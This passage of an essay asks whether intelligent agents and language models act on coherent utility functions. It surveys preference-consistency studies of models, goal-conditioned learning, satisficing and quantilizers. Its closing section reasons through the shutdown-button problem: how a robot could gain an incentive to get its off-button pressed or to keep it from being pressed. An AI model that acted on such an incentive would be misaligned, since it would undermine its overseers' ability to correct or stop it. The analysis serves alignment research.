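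People drop the inferior combination as soon as they see the totals, which supports this reading. They seem to have wanted more money all along and to have missed how to get it. But this is little evidence of what else they want. In the combined version of the London experiment, people still divided between the three other combinations, each of which would be the best choice under some utility function. Preferring $250 to $240 doesn't show that someone has a single utility function for money, friendship and health.

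Random slips can't be the whole explanation either, because they would go in all directions. In the American experiment 73% chose A and D and only 3% chose B and C, a difference far too large to come from carelessness. The errors have to follow a rule, such as considering each decision on its own (narrow bracketing), and that rule then plays the same role as the limits in the first reading. Narrow bracketing is also not always a mistake, given Camara's result about the limits of computation.

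The error reading risks being too flexible, because its supporters can dismiss any inconvenient choice as a mistake. To avoid this, they should say beforehand which corrections will help, such as more time, a calculator or a display of the totals. If people's choices in different domains then converge on what a single function predicts, the reading gains support. The experiments on bets provide some of this evidence, but only for small sets of gambles.

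Games are harder to fit into this reading. A chess player who is reminded mid-game that the result won't matter tomorrow will probably agree and keep trying to win, and she hasn't overlooked anything in doing so. With captured values, a reminder could work either way. Someone who remembers that she bought the step counter for her health might stop pacing the hallway at midnight, or she might decide that the number now matters to her.

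## Whether more intelligent agents are more consistent

In the Dutch budget experiment, people with more education made slightly more consistent choices. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that agents become more consistent as they become more capable. chaosmage compared species and had the opposite impression, that a model with a utility function approximates the behaviour of less intelligent organisms more easily. If that trend continued beyond humans, an AGI would fit a utility function even worse than we do.

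### Simple creatures with few options

Oscar Cunningham gave the example of the Sphex wasp, which checks its nest again whenever someone moves its prey. The wasp is predictable but doesn't pursue a goal consistently. Cunningham thought people come closer to having a utility function because they can consider several plans and choose the one they prefer. Predicting such an agent more or less requires reproducing its thinking, which takes longer the more intelligent the agent is, whether or not it maximises anything.

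Another commenter thought simple organisms look like utility maximisers only because they have so few behaviours. If you put a human in an environment with as few options as a cat has, the human would probably look just as simple.

An agent that chooses among more options can contradict itself more often even if it is more consistent about any few of them. Preferences can go round in a circle only if there are at least three options. A creature that chooses between three foods has one set of three in which this could happen, while an agent with ten options has 120. If the chance of a circle in any set of three is 5% for the creature and 1% for the agent, we should expect 0.05 circles from the creature and 1.2 from the agent. The agent is a fifth as likely to have circular preferences about any three options, but an observer is much more likely to see it contradict itself. A fair comparison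 would measure how often each contradicts itself over the same number of similar choices.

Intelligent behaviour can also look erratic when it isn't. chaosmage had pointed to the fool's errands that occasionally benefit everyone, and Cunningham replied that a utility maximiser will go on such errands if they are likely enough to teach it something useful. For example, suppose you will eat out ten times in a town where you know one restaurant, worth 6 to you per dinner. A second restaurant has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 2. For a single dinner it is a bad choice, with an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. But if you try it on the first night and then go to whichever is better, you can expect

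0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (2 + 9 × 6) = 69.2

over the ten dinners, against 60 if you never try it. This doesn't explain the people who died in canoes on the Pacific, unless they put a high value on a small chance of finding land or on what later settlers would gain.

### A survey of impressions

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, proposed what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence: more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. The instructions defined coherence in several ways, including how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as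 optimising a single fixed utility function. None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the higher one group ranked an entity's intelligence on average, the less coherent the other group thought it was. Participants also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

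The people who ranked the entities largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed wildly, so they may have understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may find intelligent entities incoherent because they don't understand what those entities are doing. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. A sea anemone would also seem more coherent because it has few options, and so few opportunities to contradict itself. Someone who had never heard of the experiments on Sphex wasps might well call the wasp highly coherent.

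The survey therefore shows how a small group of well-informed people see these entities. It gives us some reason to doubt that intelligence obviously goes with single-mindedness, because these people saw no such connection in the cases they knew. But nobody recorded any choices, so we can't use it to compare how well a crow's choices and a wasp's satisfy the axioms. Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot study with suggestive results.

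Sohl-Dickstein nevertheless concluded that we should worry less about an AI relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, replied that the arguments are too weak to support this conclusion, and that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 40% of it coherently has an effective capability of 40, so it is much better at getting what it pursues despite being less coherent.

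### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 language models thousands of questions about its preferences. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and various sizes of Llama and Qwen. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two at a time and asked it to choose the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

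They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each option half the time.

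The researchers tested whether the fitted utilities predict answers that weren't used in fitting them. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, and the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Random choices would make this 25%, because two of the eight ways to answer three comparisons are circular.

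Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require more than a ranking without circles, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries. If a model's fitted utilities are 2 for $100 and −1 for nothing, an even chance of either should have a utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. We can compare this with the utility fitted to the model's choices about the lottery itself. The two were closer, on average, in more capable models. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

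These results are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side because they concern prediction and show a trend across many models. They cover models' answers to questions about their preferences.

### When the order of the options decides

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" may choose by position. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it reliably chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities much more accurate for a wide range of models.

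The improvement suggests that models mostly choose by position when two outcomes are close in value, but it doesn't show that they are exactly indifferent. GPT-4o might instead have a preferential gap between the money and the car, in which case it would choose by position over a range of amounts. The published example jumps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, so it fits both explanations.

Averaging also removes the effect of order before anyone measures consistency. This is reasonable if we want to know how a model ranks outcomes overall. But an assistant making a purchase considers the options in only one order, and in close cases it might buy whichever came first.

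Wording could have a similar effect. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the option labels. They also asked the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, but the published heatmaps cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A strong correlation is also compatible with many reversals between outcomes of nearly equal value.

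Changing the kind of question makes a bigger difference. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They think the choices reveal a hidden value. One could equally say that the model answers the two kinds of question inconsistently, and that the utility function fitted to its choices doesn't describe its direct answers.

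### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested newer models with a more demanding method. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. For an outcome about freedom of speech, the lowest rung might describe a country that jails its critics and the highest a country that protects them by law. They compared each rung of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model chooses rung 4 over some statement half the time, it should choose rung 5 over that statement at least as often.

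A ladder passes against a given statement if each rung wins at least as large a share of choices as the rung before it. On average across the models, ladders passed 59.5% of the time. The table gives the results for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
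|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six cases and helped the small GPT-5.4 models most. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version in both columns, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale. They add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

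The failures are real contradictions, because the models chose the better of two rungs on a ladder about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. So a model may prefer rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to some other statement, and that statement to rung 5. Such circles were rare in *Utility Engineering*. One likely reason is that three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring rungs are close together by design.

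The pass rate makes the models look worse than they are, though. A ladder has six steps and fails if there is a dip at any of them. If each step had an independent 8.3% chance of a dip, the pass rate would be 0.917^6, or about 59.5%. Statements on higher rungs mostly won a larger share of choices, and a simple statistical model based on a statement's rung predicted new choices well.

A ladder also passes if the share doesn't change at all, so a model that rejected every rung in favour of the other statement would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices responded less to the rungs than those of most other models, so some of its apparent consistency may come from ignoring the differences between rungs. Some of the gains from reasoning may have the same cause, since reasoning also made a detectable upward trend less common in all three GPT-5.4 models.

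### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank options consistently without being consistent about how much better one is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by describing a customer to six language models and asking them to judge what she would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for another that costs $350. The first flight is $100 below her limit and the second is $150 below, so the second could cost $50 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $20, no single set of dollar values fits all three estimates. Ford and colleagues asked each question many times to average out random variation, and still found large inconsistencies, especially between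 questions about one item and questions about two.

These are a model's judgments about somebody else, so they are weak evidence of any preferences of its own. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer whatever she buys, which is reasonable for a cheap hotel but less so for an apartment. Still, developers already use such judgments to estimate customers' utility functions, and the estimate may depend on the kind of question they ask.

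### Preferences that don't affect the work

If a model has a utility function in more than a descriptive sense, its preferences should influence what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this influence in seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average. Size made little difference to this figure, which was 93.6% for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus.

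The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They were told that if a piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake. Pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A model with those outcomes as goals should have won more often, if it was able to write better.

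They were able to. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for greater effort, the resulting pieces won 76.8% of comparisons. The models weren't ignoring the sponsor either, because pieces written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% against pieces with no sponsor. The likeliest explanation is that the rankings show which answer a model gives when asked to compare outcomes, and that they have little effect on how well it writes. (A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, but then the harmful causes should have made no difference.)

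Stated preferences can still matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment in which models' donation advice followed their preferences, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, and found that these estimates described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

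### Systematic and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2023 survey, measured consistency by looking at models' mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, but no single wrong goal explains mistakes that differ each time.

They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

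A model's bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the following example, the right answer is 10 and each model answers twice.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
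| Small | 12 and 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Large | 9 and 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The large model's answers vary exactly as much as the small model's. Its error-incoherence is four times as high only because its answers are less biased.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions and for code. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In most tests, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

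Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that the random share of models' errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that happened to be longer than usual had a larger random share of errors than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

Among the Qwen3 models, the random share fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

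Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. If the large model in the table averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, its bias² would stay at 1, and its error-incoherence would drop to 50%. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases.

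*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to defining incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Under this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The table above supports this objection. Hägele and colleagues say in their summary of the "Hot Mess" paper that bias and variance both fall as models grow. Measured by variance itself, larger models are more consistent on the same questions, even where variance accounts for more of their remaining errors.

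An agent can also make random errors while pursuing a single goal. A student who wants full marks and guesses whenever she doesn't know the answer will make very inconsistent mistakes, although her goal never changes. Hägele and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting the leading models assign a probability to each option, so that an unsure model didn't have to guess. But a model trying to repair a program can still fail in a different way each time.

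Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a known right answer. It can't detect a goal that nobody thought to test for. If developers reward the wrong thing, a model may pursue it very consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of bias to become relatively more important as models improve.

### Three kinds of consistency

These studies appear to contradict one another partly because they measure different things. Someone might always give the same answer when asked which of two restaurants she prefers, yet often get lost on the way to the one she chose. Her brother might always find his way but choose whichever restaurant's sign he sees first. Knowing this about them, we still wouldn't know whether either of them organises a whole life around food.

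The restaurant rankings correspond to the *consistency of stated preferences*, which Mazeika and colleagues measured. This consistency rises with capability when the outcomes differ clearly in value. The trend is much less regular when the options are close in value, and asking the question in another form may produce conflicting answers.

Finding the way corresponds to *consistency of action over a long task*. Hägele and colleagues come closest to measuring this, though most of their tasks were single questions. More capable models make fewer errors of both kinds, but each extra step adds another chance that a random slip will affect the result. A model with a 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong at each step will finish 90% of ten-step tasks without such a slip, but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. A better model with a 0.5% chance per step will finish just 22% of three-hundred-step tasks.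 The better model is more reliable on any given task, but people who see it only on the longer tasks might reasonably think it had become more erratic.

The third quantity is *pursuit of one goal*, which requires that an agent's actions in different tasks serve the same end. None of these experiments measures it. An agent could rank outcomes perfectly and finish every task while pursuing whatever goal it was last given. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether agents put more effort into outcomes they prefer, which pursuit of one goal would require, and found no sign of this in their writing tasks.

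Yudkowsky's prediction therefore has some support for the first kind of consistency and, on tasks of a fixed length, for the second. The prediction is about agents much more intelligent than those in these experiments, and Sohl-Dickstein allows that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. chaosmage's observation about simpler organisms rests mostly on impressions, which the Sphex wasp shows can be very misleading. It remains doubtful that general intelligence needs a single goal, because a model can become more consistent in both measured ways without acquiring one.

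## Adopting a utility function for one task

chaosmage suggested that an AGI could take up a utility function for a while, as a chess player does. We can state this more exactly. The agent receives a goal g and acts by a policy

π(action | situation, g),

a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation when the agent has that goal. At some point it stops, and afterwards it can receive another goal. Researchers call such an agent *goal-conditioned*.

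Given the same position and the same chances, a good policy for the tournament player picks the sharp line if the extra input g is "win" and the safe line if g is "avoid losing". Shannon's machine has no such input, so someone who wanted it to play for a draw would have to rewrite it.

We could give the agent a single utility function, U(outcome, g), by treating g as part of the outcome. But as with the animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes tired, the agent's behaviour wouldn't fix an exchange rate between utility under one goal and utility under another. If we multiply the values for cooking by a thousand, the agent will make the same chess moves and omelettes as before, because someone else decides which goal it gets. The exchange rate matters only if the agent can influence which goal it receives.

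### Learning to take a goal as an input

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, often by estimating a *value function* V(s), the total future reward it can expect from situation s. This function serves much the same purpose as a chess program's evaluation function. An ordinary value function covers only one goal. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one learner with many goals back to Kaelbling in 1993. In 2011, a system called Horde used the same experience to learn a separate value function for each goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced such collections with a single function V(s, g), where g is the goal.

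If a robot may have to get from any room to any other in a building with 100 rooms, counting trips that start and end in the same room, it has 10,000 values to learn. Schaul and colleagues' method splits these into one list of numbers for each situation and another for each goal. With seven numbers in each list, the robot needs 1,400 numbers instead of 10,000. A trained network can also produce a list for a goal not used in training, and Schaul and colleagues showed that the resulting values can be good enough to act on.

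*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual way of training such agents. Each goal g has its own reward function. Every episode begins with a starting situation and a goal drawn at random, and the goal stays the same until the episode ends. The agent therefore never practices dropping a goal halfway, and its actions don't affect which goal comes next.

### Reward functions first given at test time

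More recent systems, called behavioural foundation models, train without a particular task and can act on a reward function they receive only afterwards. They can do this because they learn which situations each policy leads to instead of how much reward it earns. Here are two invented policies for a humanoid robot, with the number of moments each spends in three postures.

| Policy | Standing | Crouching | Lying | Total if standing earns 1 | Total if crouching earns 1 and lying 2 |
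|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

The numbers in the posture columns don't depend on the rewards, so the robot can learn them before anyone has decided what it should do. Given a reward function, it only has to multiply and add to find that A is better for the first task and B for the second. A real system has a continuous range of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z. To find the label for a reward function r, it averages r(s) × B(s) over a sample of situations s, where B(s) is a list of numbers it has learned for each situation. It then runs the policy with that label, without further training.

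Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built a system of this kind called Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human figure. They trained it on about 29 hours of recorded human movement, without giving it any of the tasks it would be tested on. They then gave it 45 reward functions for behaviours such as jumping or moving forward. On average, Meta Motivo reached 61% of the score of a standard learning algorithm trained from scratch on each task, and a larger version reached 72%. Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds per task, including the time to carry it out. A planner that used the simulator to search for good movements scored about 18% higher than the smaller version, but took at least half an hour to produce ten seconds of movement.

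Meta Motivo did better with human judges than its scores suggest. Fifty judges watched clips of Meta Motivo and the separately trained agents, and judged that the two performed the tasks about equally often. They thought Meta Motivo moved more like a human in 83% of cases, and the separately trained agents in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what to do with the arms. The separately trained agents did whatever earned the most reward, while Meta Motivo had learned to stay close to human movement whatever the task. A temporary goal can therefore leave a lot unspecified if the agent has suitable habits that don't change with the goal.

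Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model struggles with movements unlike those in the recordings, such as moving on the ground, and it can't find its way around a room or handle objects. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a real humanoid robot. A single model responded to rewards for sitting, crouching and walking at a chosen speed, and adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. The paper demonstrates this on selected tasks but gives no scores for the real robot. In simulation, the version fit for a real robot scored about 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information about its body, and the same reward function occasionally led to a very poor policy.

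One difficulty is translating a reward function into a label. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that systems commonly do this by finding the closest overall fit to the rewards, which need not lead to the best policy. For instance, if one situation in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a fit that predicts no reward anywhere has an average squared error of just 0.001, but it misses the only situation that earns a reward.

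These systems also need someone to supply the goal. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that current methods need a set of situations already labelled with their rewards. It proposes an agent that tries out different policies and learns from the results which of them earn reward, but the reward still comes from outside the agent.

### What competence at many goals requires

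An agent that can pursue many different goals needs some things to stay the same when its goal changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that one of these is knowledge of how the world works. Their agents are goal-conditioned policies. A goal is to bring about a certain situation, either at the next step or eventually, and goals can be combined into sequences or alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

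The theorem assumes only competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another, then someone who knows only the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and at most about 0.03 at depth 501. The further ahead an agent's goals reach, the more accurate its knowledge has to be.

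The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to find out how often without pulling it ourselves. We tell the agent that it succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most five times in ten pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than five times. If the agent presses blue, its policy treats the second result as more likely. We then offer the same choice with six in place of five. If the agent switches to red, the door probably opens about 60% of the time.

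Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the result of its next action, because even perfect choices by such an agent aren't enough to work out the probabilities. The original theorem covers environments that the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

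This bears on whether general intelligence requires a utility function because Savage's theorem attributes two things to a coherent agent, beliefs and utilities. Richens and colleagues don't assume the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage, and they note that current AI systems violate them. They show that an agent competent at many long tasks must have something like the first of Savage's two ingredients. The second can be an input that changes from task to task. (The theorem doesn't rule out that the agent also has a goal of its own. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan, only that the policy contains it.)

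### The fire alarm

Someone still has to choose g and decide when to drop it. Suppose a chess player hears a fire alarm during an even game. By the usual scoring, playing on is worth about ½ to her, and leaving is a loss, worth 0. The chess function ranks playing on above leaving because it scores only the result of the game, not her safety. More skill at chess wouldn't change that ranking, so if she leaves, it is because of something other than the function she has been maximising.

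A larger utility function could determine when she leaves the game. If being caught in a fire would be as bad for her as losing 10,000 games, she should leave when the probability p of being caught satisfies 10,000p > ½, or p > 1/20,000. This explains why people react differently to the first alarm of the week and the fifth. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) describes a learning system with a similar structure, in which a higher-level value function selects a skill and a lower-level one selects the actions while that skill is in use. But if the higher-level function covers everything the agent might do, the agent has a single utility function, and chaosmage's proposal has only moved it up a level. A more modest version could rank a handful of activities in one building for one day and leave all other decisions to whoever installed the agent.

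The chess player could also follow a rule to leave when the alarm sounds, without comparing chess with fire. If the rule has absolute priority, it works like the safety-first rule that violates continuity, and no ordinary utility function fits it. Organisations use roles in a similar way. An arbiter can stop the clocks and a fire warden can empty the hall without judging what the game was worth. Rules work badly when they conflict or don't cover the situation. If the player also has a rule to help anyone who can't walk, she needs a third rule to decide which comes first, perhaps depending on how bad the smoke is. As people settle more of these conflicts consistently, their rulebook gets closer to a utility function, though it never has to become a complete one.

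Incomplete preferences make it easy to take up one goal after another, but they help less with the alarm. A player who has finished her game may have no preference between another game and cooking dinner, so she can do whichever a friend suggests without going against any preference. But she should have a preference between playing chess and escaping a fire. For interruptions that matter, the agent needs a definite preference or a rule.

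The last candidate is an outside user who sets the goal and later removes it. This is the normal arrangement in goal-conditioned learning, and it lets an agent be useful at many tasks without comparing them. The user's own preferences may be full of gaps and contradictions. The disadvantage is that the user has to be present and paying attention, because the robot will keep playing chess until the user changes its goal.

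Changing the goal from outside is easy when the tasks involve only posture. Li and colleagues gave their robot a series of target poses, and it moved smoothly from each to the next. Changing the goal is harder when the first task has changed things in the world. *Causeway* (2026), which studies robots that follow instructions in words, uses the term "task island" for a situation in which a robot can't carry out a new instruction that it would have carried out from the usual starting position. In one test in *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a robot building a pyramid of cubes is told to build one with a different cube on top, so its unfinished work is in the way. In *DeRail* (2026), a robot switches between ten tasks in the same scene, which makes 90 possible switches. When the instruction changes, the designers' test software, rather than the robot's policy, discards the robot's planned actions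 and, for some robots, clears the memory of the old task.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, regards utility as a measuring stick that is useful in some situations. This fits the chess player well. A carpenter uses a ruler to compare lengths while making a shelf, but not to decide whether to make the shelf or whether to stop when the doorbell rings. The proposal is therefore incomplete, because a description of an agent's utility functions doesn't explain what leads the agent to adopt one.

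Whatever makes the player leave the game has to respond to facts that the chess utility function ignores and be able to overrule that function. It needn't be a utility function itself, because a rule or another person can do both in familiar cases. An agent that works alone for months will meet many more kinds of interruption. If it weighs the common ones inconsistently, it may keep starting and abandoning the same two jobs. As with money pumps, this risk doesn't give the agent a reason to have a preference about every possible interruption.

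### Goals that can be completed

An agent given a single task may not stop when the task is done. Yudkowsky's example is a robot that values only a full cauldron. If one bucket gives a 0.99 chance that the cauldron is full, and eleven buckets give a 0.999 chance because they allow for spills and leaks, the robot has a reason to keep pouring after the first bucket.

| Buckets | Chance that the cauldron is full | Value if only success counts | Value if each bucket costs 0.01 |
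|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.889 |

If only success counts, the robot prefers eleven buckets to one, because the ten extra buckets add 0.009 to its chance of success. Any penalty above 0.0009 per bucket reverses that preference, so a penalty of 0.01 is more than enough.

But this limits only the robot's use of buckets. It may still flood the room with a hose, because using the hose carries no penalty. To prevent this, we could penalize every effect on the world apart from the full cauldron. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky considered this idea and found it hard to define an effect. If we count the things that an action disturbs, then once the robot learns about gravity, it will conclude that moving anything disturbs every particle in the universe a little, so all actions carry the same penalty.

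One could instead penalize the robot for how far the world ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that cured someone's cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, since the patient would have died without its help. And if the weather is chaotic, almost any action will eventually move all the air in the atmosphere to different places, so the penalty would give the robot little reason not to rearrange the air as it likes.

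A simpler option is a ten-minute time limit, which rules out an endless series of buckets. The robot can still do a lot of damage in that time, and it can start something that continues afterwards, such as a second machine that keeps pouring. To remove its reason for doing that, the designers could also make its utility depend only on whether the cauldron is full at the deadline. The robot then gains no utility from affecting anything later, so it also has no reason to prevent the cauldron from overflowing a minute after the deadline.

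Another approach is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A robot that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success can stop after one bucket. It doesn't maximise expected utility under the cauldron function, because it may accept a plan with a 0.96 chance when it knows of one with 0.99. But using eleven buckets or flooding the building would also meet the threshold. The threshold gives the robot no reason to prefer the modest plan, so its choice depends on which acceptable plan it happens to consider first.

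Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed *quantilizers* in 2016 to address this problem. A quantilizer starts with a collection of plans we have some reason to trust, such as those people would come up with for the same task. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With 1,000 human plans and q = 0.1, it picks one of the best 100. This plan is usually better than an average one, and much less extreme than the highest-scoring plan that a powerful search could find.

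Taylor's method comes with a guarantee. If one in 10,000 human plans would be disastrous, then even if every disastrous plan scores well enough to be among the top tenth, the quantilizer picks one with a probability of at most

(1/10,000) / 0.1 = 1/1,000.

More generally, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a human plan picked at random, however we measure harm. This bound doesn't hold for a maximiser, which is certain to choose a disastrous plan if that plan has the highest score.

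The guarantee is only as good as the plans we start with, and somebody has to choose those plans. It also weakens with repetition. If each of 1,000 independent tasks carries a risk of 1/1,000, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. And it provides little protection on tasks that people can hardly do. If only one human plan in a million would work, q has to be about a millionth for the quantilizer to succeed reliably. The formula then gives an upper limit of 100 for the probability of disaster, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers are therefore most reassuring for tasks that people already do fairly well.

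### A stake in the switch

Suppose we solve the problem of effort and give the robot two utility functions, one for filling the cauldron and one for shutting down safely, with a button that determines which applies. If the robot combines the two functions into one and looks ahead, it will have a preference about whether the button is pressed, so it may not simply fill the cauldron until someone presses the button and then shut down, as it seems it should.

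Suppose the robot expects a utility of 0.99 from filling the cauldron and 0.999 from shutting down, because shutting down is easier. It then does slightly better if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. If shutting down had an expected utility of only 0.9, the robot would have a reason to keep the button from being pressed. The same applies to any two tasks. For example, an assistant that expects to score higher at cooking than at chess has a reason to influence which of them you ask for.

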